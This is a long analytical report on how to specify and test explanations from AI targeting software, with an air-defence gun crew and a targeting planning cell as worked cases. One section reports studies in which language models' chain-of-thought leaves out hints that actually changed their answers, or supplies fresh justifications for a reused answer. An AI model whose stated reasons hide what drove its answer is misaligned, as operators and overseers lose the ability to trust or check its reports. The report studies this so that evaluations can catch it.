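Testers can check an explanation by changing the feature it names. For the whaler, they could edit the image to replace the harpoon with realistic-looking deck and run the classifier again. If the score for "patrol boat" drops from 20% to 5%, while replacing an equally large patch of sea changes almost nothing, the harpoon probably mattered. If replacing the harpoon barely changes the score, the explanation may be wrong, or another feature may be enough to support the score. Testers should therefore also change several features at once. The planning cell can run a similar check by removing the intercepted call from the evidence on building seven.

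*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies the same check to ten language models. Each model proposes an edit that would reverse its own answer, and the explanation counts as faithful if the edit actually reverses it. The study separately measures how small the edit is and whether it involves words that people had marked as relevant, because an edit can reverse the answer without matching human reasoning.

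The second check is to replace the model's learned values with random ones and produce the explanation again. A randomised classifier has lost whatever it learned about ships, so its heatmap should look different. If the heatmap still outlines the harpoon, the method is probably tracing edges in the photograph. Passing this check shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way, so it can't replace the first check.

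Testers should also repeat the explanation with a slightly altered input, such as the same image moved by two pixels or made a little brighter. If the scores stay the same while the heatmap moves from a ship's bow to its stern, nobody should rely on the heatmap. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model may produce different answers and explanations even for identical input. A single run therefore can't establish that an explanation is faithful. Ten runs would show how much the explanation varies, but an explanation that stays the same can still be false.

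A buyer shouldn't assume the supplier has done any of this. According to *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (2025), interpretability has not always been a central concern in research on classifying ships from radar images.

### Do language models report their real reasons?

Many language models write out steps before they answer (chain-of-thought reasoning). These steps may not show how the model reached its answer, though an analyst could easily assume they do. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four tests from earlier research: asking for the answer without the reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, rewording it, and replacing it with filler. If the answer stays the same despite an inserted mistake or the filler, the model probably didn't need the written steps. Models can also correct a mistake internally without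 changing the written steps, according to *Opening the Black Box* (2026).

In another test, the question includes a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, its reasoning should mention the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model.

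The type of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged it in 79.4% of cases when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but in only 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. That could be a problem for the planning cell, because a model given last week's nomination of a building might repeat it for that reason and then write a fresh justification.

A keyword search also found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Some answers may have been too short to mention the hint, but an operator who sees only the answer still misses its influence.

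These percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search rated 74.4% of them faithful. Adding a panel of three language models for the unclear cases raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint was a reason for the answer or merely mentioned, rated 69.7% faithful. One model ranked first under the panel method and seventh under Claude. A contract that requires "90% faithful" reasoning must therefore specify the test and the judge.

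Mayne and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because they ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models cases such as a patient's details, then changed up to two details. Five other language models predicted the new answers, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

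(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained useful information. These explanations were slightly more useful than those by models from other families that had given the same answer. But about 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. The average score was 6% on moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes cases.

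These results are compatible with Young's, because an explanation can describe most of what drives a model's answers and still omit a planted hint. The questions tested were also much tidier than a targeting file. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, and that models may keep writing long after their answer is settled. The planning cell can reasonably use such text to find things to check, but shouldn't count it as evidence that a building is a military objective.

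### More persuasive explanations did not improve decisions

Even if a language model's explanation is faithful, its wording may persuade people to follow a wrong prediction. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants judged from a description whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. They saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o's predictions were right about 67% to 76% of the time.

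The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The somewhat persuasive style had a similar but weaker effect. Reliance declined with the extreme style, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

People can rely on an AI more without becoming more accurate if they also follow more of its wrong predictions. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time. If an explanation makes people follow its right predictions 3 percentage points more often and its wrong ones 7 points more often, they gain 2.1 points of accuracy (0.7 × 3) and lose the same amount (0.3 × 7). In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which much of the extra reliance occurred when the AI was wrong.

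People also took longest to respond after extremely persuasive explanations. The timer started only once the whole text had appeared, so the measured times leave out much of the reading, which a gun crew would also need time for. The participants weren't soldiers and saw one fixed text per decision, so an analyst who can question the software might do better. Still, the experiment gives a buyer little reason to pay for more eloquent explanations.

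### Matching methods to the two cases

Most of the six methods are too slow or too detailed for the crew to use during an alert, but testers can use them beforehand to set warnings and limits. The planning cell has time for all six but should use only those that have passed the checks on similar material. In the table, poor information means noisy, missing, old or conflicting data. None of the six methods can reliably expose a decoy.

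| Method | Gun, good information | Gun, poor information | Cell, good information | Cell, poor information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | On screen, as one or two facts | On screen, with any failed sensor named | To show how one program's output affected the next | To show which rules relied on old or missing data |
| Heatmap | For testers; on screen only as a marker on the object | For testers, to see whether fog or snow affects the score | To direct the analyst to part of an image | To decide where to point the next drone's camera |
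| LIME | For testers | For testers, repeated with added noise | To estimate which inputs mattered, if repeated runs agree | Only as a lead, because small errors in the data may change it |
| Similar examples | In training, including known confusions | In training; a poor match can trigger an "unfamiliar object" warning | With the confirmed identity of each past building | To show that the library contains no close match |
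| Counterfactual | Before the shift, to help set limits | Before the shift, to learn which sensor failures change the label | To find the source that most affects the score | To choose which doubtful source to check first |
| Language-model text | Not during an alert | Not during an alert | As a guide to the original sources, with links | Only with conflicts and gaps listed separately |

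## Testing whether explanations improve operators' decisions

An explanation can describe the software correctly without improving an operator's decisions. To find out whether it helps, testers have to compare the decisions operators make with and without it, on cases where the testers already know the right answer.

### Setting up the test

Testers should first define what counts as accepting or rejecting. The gun's crew accepts by doing nothing, so if a gunner is still reading when the eight seconds run out, testers have to count that as an acceptance. Laboratories often use other rules. Tatasciore and colleagues scored a missed deadline as a wrong answer. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), operators had two minutes to classify between 6 and 15 items as hostile or not. Their results roughly fitted a model in which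 each item took 12 seconds and the system assigned any leftover items at random. Error rates measured under either rule would not carry over to the gun. The planning cell can also ask for another look at a building, which testers should count separately because it is neither an acceptance nor a rejection.

The cases must include known errors, preferably ones the system has made, shown with the explanations it produced. A recording of a helicopter that the gun misclassified as a drone is ideal. If testers only swap the label on a correctly classified case, the explanation will contradict the label and operators will spot the error too easily. Tatasciore and colleagues also put small errors into the display for 10% of the cases where the advice was correct, without changing the recommendation, so participants couldn't rely on rejecting the advice whenever they noticed a mistake.

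Testers will find it harder to establish the right answers for the planning cell. They can use past target nominations if someone later confirmed what the building was, though these may be easier to judge than unconfirmed ones. They can also stage buildings at a training range.

Testers should vary time and information separately. A small test for the gun could have four conditions, giving operators either 8 or 30 seconds, with all sensors working or one jammed. Averaging the results across all four could hide that a display improves decisions when all sensors work but worsens them when one is jammed. For the cell, testers might allow ten minutes or two hours and supply fresh or month-old photographs.

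Each operator should use both displays, with half of them starting on each, so that practice doesn't favour one. The cases should be different but equally hard. The explanation should be the only difference between the displays, because if the new one also has a better map, the map may be the reason decisions improve. If operators will have to open explanations themselves in real use, they should have to do so in the test. In the 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, letting people choose how much to see made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did. Measuring the software alone and the operators alone is also useful, since a hurried person with an aid can do worse than the aid by itself.

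The participants should be trained operators, including some from the night shift, because fuller displays seem to help mainly people who control their attention well, which tired operators may not. They need equal practice with both displays. Testers should wait until the end to tell participants whether they and the software were right, because a planning cell seldom finds out. Tatasciore and colleagues told participants after every mission.

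### Why trust and satisfaction ratings are not enough

In the same experiment, the fuller display raised ratings of trust and usability and lowered reported workload, but participants caught no more of the wrong advice. People's trust can change without any change in what they notice, so a supplier who measured only ratings would have called this a complete success. In the low-information convoy experiment, a supplier relying on ratings would have marked down the best display.

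People's ratings of their own understanding have a similar weakness. In their review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir describe an experiment that measured situation awareness in two ways. Participants' scores improved on factual questions asked during pauses in the simulation, but not on a questionnaire in which they rated their own awareness. The questionnaire may instead measure how confident people are in their awareness.

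Ratings are still worth collecting, because operators may switch off a display they hate. They just shouldn't decide whether it passes.

### Sensitivity and response bias

An explanation can change two things at once: how well operators tell right advice from wrong, and how willing they are to agree with any advice at all. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates them. It uses two rates:

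- H, the share of right recommendations that operators accept
- F, the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept

Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well operators tell the two apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias, written c, measures how readily they agree:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. It is 0 for a rate of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A d′ of 0 means operators accept wrong advice as often as right advice. A negative c means they lean towards agreeing. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, Tatasciore and colleagues replace 0% with 0.5 ÷ n and 100% with (n − 0.5) ÷ n, where n is the number of cases.

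Suppose operators judge 200 recommendations with each display, of which 150 are right and 50 are wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 120 of 150 (80%) | 141 of 150 (94%) |
| Right advice rejected | 30 | 9 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 30 of 50 (60%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20 | 23 |
| Accuracy | 150 ÷ 200 = 75% | 168 ÷ 200 = 84% |
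| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.10 | 1.55 − (−0.10) ≈ 1.66 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.73 |

Accuracy and sensitivity both improve a good deal, but the number of wrong recommendations operators accept rises from 20 to 23 because they become much more willing to agree. If their bias stayed at −0.29, the better sensitivity would cut wrong acceptances to about 15.

Other summary figures also obscure the problem. Campagner et al. (2026) list several measures of reliance, including how often people agree with the software and the ratio of correct to incorrect disagreements. In this example, agreement rises from 70% to 82%. The ratio triples, from 30 ÷ 30 to 27 ÷ 9, even though the number of wrong recommendations that operators reject falls from 30 to 27.

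With explanations, operators reject 21 fewer right recommendations but accept three more wrong ones, so explanations reduce the total harm only if a wrong acceptance is less than seven times as bad as a wrong rejection. The commander in the earlier example considered shooting down a friendly helicopter 20 times as bad as letting a drone through. On that scale, explanations increase the total harm from 430 (20 × 20 + 30) to 469 (23 × 20 + 9).

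A weapon's requirement therefore has to limit how often operators accept wrong recommendations, separately from how often they accept right ones. Otherwise a supplier could offset more wrongful attacks with more correct ones, which the law doesn't allow, since distinction applies to each attack. The requirement also has to set a minimum for accepting right recommendations, because a crew could meet the limit by always pressing the stop button. A clause might read: "In every tested condition, operators accept no more than 10% of wrong recommendations and at least 85% of right ones." Someone with authority over the weapon has to choose the two percentages.

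### What reviews of transparency research find

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments published between 2000 and January 2021 in fields where mistakes endanger people. Seventeen met their criteria, about half of them military. The results depended on what participants had to do.

| Participants' task | Studies | Performance with more transparency | Workload | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
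| Judge the software's proposals | 6 | More accurate in three, no effect in one | No change | Shorter in two, longer in one, unchanged in one |
| Supervise and take over when needed | 5 | Mostly better | Mostly unchanged or lower | Shorter in some |
| Only monitor | 6 | Little measured | Mixed | Little measured |

This looks encouraging for both the cell, whose work resembles the first row, and the crew, whose work resembles the second. Only two of the 17 studies found a higher workload, so the fear of overloading operators seems somewhat exaggerated, at least for displays that fit into the main screen.

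But this review counts the direction of each result, not its size. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, which pooled the sizes of effects from ten studies, could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. There may still be a benefit, because ten studies with conflicting results leave a wide margin of uncertainty. Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment with 24 participants on software for planning maintenance, and found no evidence that showing a rationale led people to use its output better. According to an announcement by TorCHI, which hosted a talk on this work, there is little evidence that transparency works as a general principle, and different versions of it have had contradictory results even in similar settings.

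Bhaskara's review for the Australian defence department's research organisation found that the display with the most information did not always produce the best outcome. A buyer therefore can't rely on published research to show that a particular display works.

Researchers also disagree about where the gains come from. In some of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people got better at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. In the later experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, people did not reliably get better at rejecting wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the advice they were given, as in the invented example. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment in which a fuller display made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. For the gun, it is safer to assume that an explanation won't help operators reject wrong advice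 until a test shows that it does.

### Cadets, students and the public

Twelve of the 17 experiments in the review used non-experts, typically students or local residents. Two related studies of aircraft identification help show how far such results apply to soldiers, though neither tested explanations.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft with 7 or 10 seconds for each, close to the gun crew's eight seconds. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, or no advice, and those who received advice could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training"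 or as still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

After receiving an AI's advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. A changed answer can be right or wrong, so these figures measure reliance on the AI, not automation bias alone. But among people who had done badly during practice, those with more background in AI used the AI's advice more accurately.

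The study didn't assign participants different levels of AI knowledge, so it can't show that a course would move a soldier along this curve. It still gives another reason for a crew's briefing to cover the gun's failures.

Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to think the public would do this task differently from the people who do it in real operations. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) then gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory course in May 2025, and 236 completed the survey for a little course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university and had taken the earlier survey in 2022.

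The main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong, adjusted for personal differences | 18.2% | 8.3% |
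| Did not switch after right advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The adjusted figures are more useful because they cover only the cases in which the AI was wrong. Their 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had finished its testing, switching in 8.5% of cases when it had and 4.6% when it had not. The young people from the general public switched about equally often either way.

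The last row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, but the figure probably includes many people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The advice was right only about half the time, so if all the rounds in the 45% were refusals of right advice, people would have refused it about nine times out of ten. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

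The 702 members of the public were much like the students who take part in most laboratory experiments. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that student samples could overstate about twofold how often military personnel accept wrong advice. Student results might therefore err on the side of caution when used to assess a weapon. But if military personnel already catch more errors, explanations have less room to help them, so the benefit measured in students may be larger than the benefit to military personnel.

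Training may not be the reason for the gap. The surveys took place three years apart, and ChatGPT appeared in between. All the cadets were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The adjusted figures account for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI, but not for these differences. The advice was also right only half the time, so someone who could identify the aircraft did well to ignore it. A crew whose gun is nearly always right may instead be tempted to accept its advice without checking. Because cadets are still students, this result can't replace a test with the gun's own crew.

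### How many trials a rare error demands

The 20 and 23 wrong acceptances in the invented example could easily differ by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 40% to 46%, testers would need more than 1,000 wrong recommendations with each display, treating every decision as independent. Checking performance against a fixed limit takes far fewer. If operators accept none of n wrong recommendations, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of wrong acceptance is below p once

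(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The last column assumes that testers wait for errors to happen naturally and that the gun makes one in every 1,000 alerts.

| Limit on wrong acceptances | Errors needed if operators accept none | Errors needed if they accept one | Average number of alerts needed to produce the errors, if operators accept none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 29,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 59,000 |
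| 1% | 299 | 473 | 299,000 |

Each condition needs its own set of at least 59 errors, so testing the 5% limit under all four combinations of time and information takes at least 236 errors. These should be spread across many operators, because 59 good decisions by one gunner are weak evidence of how other operators would decide.

Staging 59,000 alerts for a test is impractical, and in a 200-alert session at the natural error rate, about 82% of operators would see no error. Testers therefore have to insert extra errors, but operators who meet an error in every fourth alert will start looking for them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people accepted significantly more wrong advice from consistently accurate systems than from systems whose accuracy varied. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) summarises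 a command-and-control experiment with a similar result. The more reliable the aid was, the more accuracy fell when it failed, and people handled its first failure especially badly.

For the gun, the first failure a gunner sees matters most, and each gunner can be tested on a first failure only once. Testers could show every gunner a long run of correct classifications and then a single wrong one. Meeting the 5% limit this way would take 59 gunners, all of whom would have to stop the gun. With fewer gunners, testers can combine a few such sessions with a larger test that has many errors, and treat the larger test's result as optimistic.

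### What laboratory tests leave out

Participants in an experiment know that nobody will die, so they are unlikely to be as afraid as a crew in combat. Fear could make a crew accept a wrong "hostile" label or reject a correct warning. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Vincennes's system correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. Puscas blames the display, so it isn't certain how much stress contributed. Testers can add stress through noise, physical exertion and surprise, but they can't ethically make a crew believe it is about to die.

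Fatigue is easier to include. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes evidence that people make more errors when they have too little to do and when they have too much. The gun's crew may go from too little to too much within a second. Testers can reproduce that change by placing one wrong alert near the end of a quiet night shift, but not by running a two-hour session full of alerts.

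Realistic equipment can also change the result. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports tests of transparency in a full nuclear plant simulator. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, licensed operators did better when information about the automation appeared next to the equipment it controlled. The operators noticed fewer problems when separate displays showed what a plant-wide system was doing, perhaps because the extra displays distracted them. A test of the gun's explanation should therefore include the radio, the map and everything else the crew has to monitor.

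Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies with experts in realistic simulations have generally supported transparency. They add that experts often supervise a continuing process instead of judging one recommendation at a time, and they urge caution with urgent decisions such as steering a ship.

Months of practice could improve or worsen the result. Crews may learn to read a display at a glance, or stop reading it because it has always been right. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues took two hours, so both were too short to show which happens. The buyer can test the same crews on delivery, after three months and after a year, with new errors each time. The buyer should also test them again after any software update that changes the classifier or its explanations.

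## Choosing between one explanation standard and several

Testing operators' decisions only helps if somebody has decided what counts as good enough. There are four plausible ways to write that standard:

- a common list of contents that every system must display
- tiers, in which the contents depend on the time available and the harm a mistake could do
- a performance standard, under which operators must catch a stated share of wrong outputs, in the time they have and under stated conditions, while designers choose the display
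- training only, with no explanation standard, just tested predictability and practice

### The case for each

A common list is the easiest to write and check. An operator who moves to another unit knows what to look for, and a supplier can't leave out the stop procedure just because no test needed it. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, takes roughly this approach. It would have military AI provide enough information about "weapon system status and decision logic" for operators to understand and control it. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, would give every recommendation a justification that the commander can trace to its sources.

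The best argument for tiers comes from engineers who certify aircraft, trains and cars. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) considers an operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine. The operator needs to know the situation, the reason for taking over, the problem the system couldn't solve and the available actions. Explaining the model's internal logic is unnecessary and may do harm, because the operator has to react fast. But a doctor reviewing a machine's diagnosis needs to know why it chose that diagnosis over the others. The air-defence crew is in much the same position as the operator, and the planning cell is closer to the doctor.

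A performance standard makes sense because a buyer can specify the result without knowing in advance what belongs on the screen. Researchers still can't say which information in an explanation helps. Confidence labels brought no overall benefit in the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues. Bhaskara describes one experiment in which people rated a display as more usable when it included reasoning and uncertainty, and another in which adding uncertainty lowered the ratings.

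Wood's argument for training alone is that familiarity lets people predict a system, while explanations can give them false confidence. Training alone also suits armed forces, which already know how to run exercises.

### Four situations

The table applies each option to the gun and the cell, with good and poor information.

| Option | Gun, clear night | Gun, fog | Cell, fresh and consistent evidence | Cell, old or conflicting evidence |
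|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common list | Too much to read | Partly impossible, because there may be no sound evidence to show | Too little, if the list is short enough for the gun | Too little, unless the list includes dates and conflicts |
| Tiers | About right | Too little, if the tier ignores visibility | About right | Impossible, if the tier requires a settled answer |
| Performance standard | About right | Possibly impossible to meet, which is a reason to restrict the gun | Too little alone, because an average can't justify a particular strike | Hard to test, because testers may not know the right answers |
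| Training only | About right | Too little, if nobody tested the gun in fog | Too little, because it doesn't show which nomination is wrong | Too little, for the same reason |

The common list is too long for the crew. If each of the six kinds of content described for the operator's display takes eight words, the crew needs 12 seconds to read all 48 at four words a second, but has only eight seconds. A designer could replace the words with symbols, but a symbol for "evidence" explains very little. The same 48 words would also omit the assumptions and rejected alternatives that the cell has time to investigate.

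Tiered standards solve this problem only if they also depend on the quality of information. Otherwise the crew gets the same display in fog as on a clear night. For the cell, a tier should require the software to show a conflict between sources rather than resolve it, because the evidence may not be enough to settle it.

A performance standard that limits only the share of wrongful engagements that operators miss can be less strict than it looks. In the earlier example of 1,000 objects, the classifier flagged 40 civilian objects in clear weather and 160 in fog. If the crew stops 90% of those engagements, the gun still fires at 4 civilian objects in clear weather and 16 in fog. To keep the number at 4 in fog, the crew would have to stop 156 of the 160, or 97.5%. The standard should therefore also limit the number of wrongful engagements that remain.

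For the cell, even a very good average isn't enough, because the commander has to judge proportionality strike by strike.

Training only works for conditions that testers have covered. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on AI in weapons, gives the same warning about learned systems. It also describes proposals to extend autonomous targeting from air defence to cities and ground operations, where unfamiliar conditions will be much more common.

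A combination seems better than any of the four alone. The performance standard can determine whether a system passes, tiers can set the conditions and the minimum contents, and a common list can specify what the system records. Training is necessary in every case.

### Letting operators choose

Designers might avoid tiers by letting operators decide how much explanation they want. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiments, using their usual vehicle task and software that was right 80% of the time.

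In the first experiment, 73 students completed 150 missions. On 100 of them, the researchers assigned either a plain or a fuller display. On the other 50, students looked at the mission for six seconds, chose a display, and then had up to 24 seconds to decide. They chose the fuller display on 39% of these missions, mostly ones they had rated as harder (5.5 out of 10 on average, against 3.9). Twelve students never chose it. In the second experiment, 88 students could click to open the fuller display at any point during a 30-second mission. They did so on 43% of missions, and 21 students never opened it.

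Students were no better at telling right advice from wrong when they could choose their display than when they used either fixed display. In the first experiment, having a choice also made them more inclined to agree with the software than the plain display did, and they reported a higher workload than in the session with assigned displays. The extra workload did not appear in the second experiment, which measured it after every mission.

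These results leave open whether choice can help. The fuller display brought no significant overall gain in sensitivity in either experiment, so even good choices could have helped little, and the students were novices. Tatasciore and colleagues cite another experiment in which people who requested explanations as needed decided faster than people who had to step through all of them, with similar accuracy. Choice may therefore save time even if it doesn't prevent mistakes.

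An older experiment, *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), also found that operators did better with a level of automation researchers set than with one they chose themselves. It is only a rough parallel, because it concerned how much of the work the machine did rather than how much it explained.

This is another reason to require that the compulsory contents appear on the screen from the start and that only further detail be optional.

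A display could instead adapt automatically, for example by switching layouts in fog. The experiments didn't test this. An adaptive display would help operators who never ask for more, but the system would have to detect the fog, and the crew would have to know both layouts. Practice seems to matter a good deal. In the second experiment, the fuller display gave no advantage to students who used it in the first 50 missions, but those who used it in the last 50 were better at telling right advice from wrong than those who had the plain one (*d* = 0.60). Tatasciore and colleagues also suspect that mixing the two displays in one session, as they did in the first experiment, disrupted how students learned to use them. For the gun, keeping one layout with a fixed place for warnings is probably safer.

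### IEEE 7001, a civilian model

Civilian engineers have already written one standard for several groups of people. IEEE, a professional body that publishes technical standards, lists IEEE 7001-2021 as an active standard with "measurable, testable levels of transparency" (IEEE, 2021). According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard has five levels for each of five groups: users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal disputes.

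*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft that preceded the final standard. An assessor checks only whether a level's defining feature is demonstrably present. The table gives the draft's levels for robots in shortened form.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
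| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined in the draft | Tools for visualising the log |

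The investigators' levels would suit the gun well. A buyer could ask for level 4, provided somebody also checks whether the logged reasons match how the gun's decisions were actually made.

The draft's levels for users don't suit the crew well. A "why did you just do that?" function explains an action only after the gun has fired. "What would you do if…?" is useful in rehearsals but not during an alert. None of the levels requires a countdown or a warning about untested conditions. Assessors also don't measure whether anyone makes better decisions, and Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can make people overconfident.

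The threshold for compliance is also very low, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. A gun supplied with only a suitable manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues warn that stating only that a system complies would be misleading, and want assessors to report the level for each group.

In Winfield and colleagues' worked example of a hospital vacuum cleaner, the manufacturer states which level it needs for each group and why it doesn't need a higher one. This is worth copying, because if the gun's supplier had to write "The crew will not see the classifier's reasoning, because it has eight seconds," a reviewer could challenge the claim or ask where that information will go instead. Winfield and colleagues hoped others would develop more precise versions for particular fields. A military version would need to add deadlines, sensor failures and a test of decisions.

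### Objections and replies

Tiers give developers a reason to call every decision urgent. US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 already suggests that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Kelly's bill has a similar weakness, because it requires supervision and a way to intervene only "when appropriate given system design". A developer could design a weapon too fast to supervise and then argue that supervision wasn't appropriate. The bill also protects weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision, and a developer might read that clause as an exemption for the gun.

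Outside events should define urgency. A defensive gun's deadline comes from the speed of the incoming object. An average of 86 seconds per target comes from the number of targets a command decided to process, so it shouldn't qualify a decision for a lower explanation tier. A reviewer can ask what would happen if the person took another hour, and classify the decision as deliberative if the only effect would be a longer queue.

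The urgent tier should also be no easier to satisfy. Any information the crew can't read during an alert has to be covered in the crew's training, the commander's limits or the log. A vehicle that will disappear in ninety seconds is a harder case, because there is little time to decide but nobody is under attack. The display can be shorter to fit the time available, but an attack still requires the same evidence.

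A crew that meets a performance standard in a simulator may still fail in combat, and no test can remove that risk. But a display that only has to contain the right items can fail in combat too, and the buyer would have no earlier measurement for comparison. A pass should therefore expire. The U.S. Senate bill would require testers to try to jam and deceive weapons, and to retest them after any significant software update or change in the operational environment. It would also create a central record of incidents, including failures in the interaction between people and machines.

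Someone has to be responsible for these checks. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines how the Pentagon's process for buying software would handle a hypothetical targeting AI. It finds no fixed step at which anyone must verify that meaningful human oversight is technically possible before the programme enters its execution phase. A performance standard also won't be much use in service unless someone finds out which strikes were wrong, and that may be even harder to ensure. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports on an inspector general's review in May of the Pentagon's work on civilian harm, which found that staff had left or moved, funding for a data platform had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

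A common list would be easier for allies and inspectors to check. An inspector can see in a few minutes whether a display has a countdown, but needs dozens of known errors and many operators to measure how well operators detect errors. Allies may also refuse to share their test data.

However, they would get most of this benefit from a common log. It could record the same items for every weapon, such as sensor inputs, classifications, screen contents and the operator's actions, without giving the crew more to read. Allies could also agree on a test procedure and watch each other's tests. They would then know how well another country's crews perform with a display, which they can't learn from a checklist.

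### Redesigning oversight of targeting software

Some proposals from 2026 would change the decision process as well as the explanation. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, the commentary behind the 86-second figure, Summers (2026) argues that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at that speed and should redesign it. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments must remain human.

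Summers would also use AI to check AI recommendations. The checking system could find relevant precedents, flag political sensitivities within a coalition, and act as a "live red team" that continually tests recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could give a commander reasons to doubt a nomination, which an ordinary explanation often leaves out. But if both systems rely on the same false intercept, both may be wrong. The commander would also have two arguments to read, and Summers accepts that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. He expects a redesign to involve more trust in the technology than governments now find comfortable. That trust should depend on testing whether commanders reject more wrong nominations with the red team than without it, and still accept the right ones.

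His example of a judgment that should stay human also shows the limits of any explanation standard. An enemy commander is in a compound near an important cultural site, and a strike would be lawful, but he is in talks with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire. British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser address whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser address whether it should. Even a perfect explanation of why software identified the compound would help the legal adviser but give the policy adviser no information about the talks.

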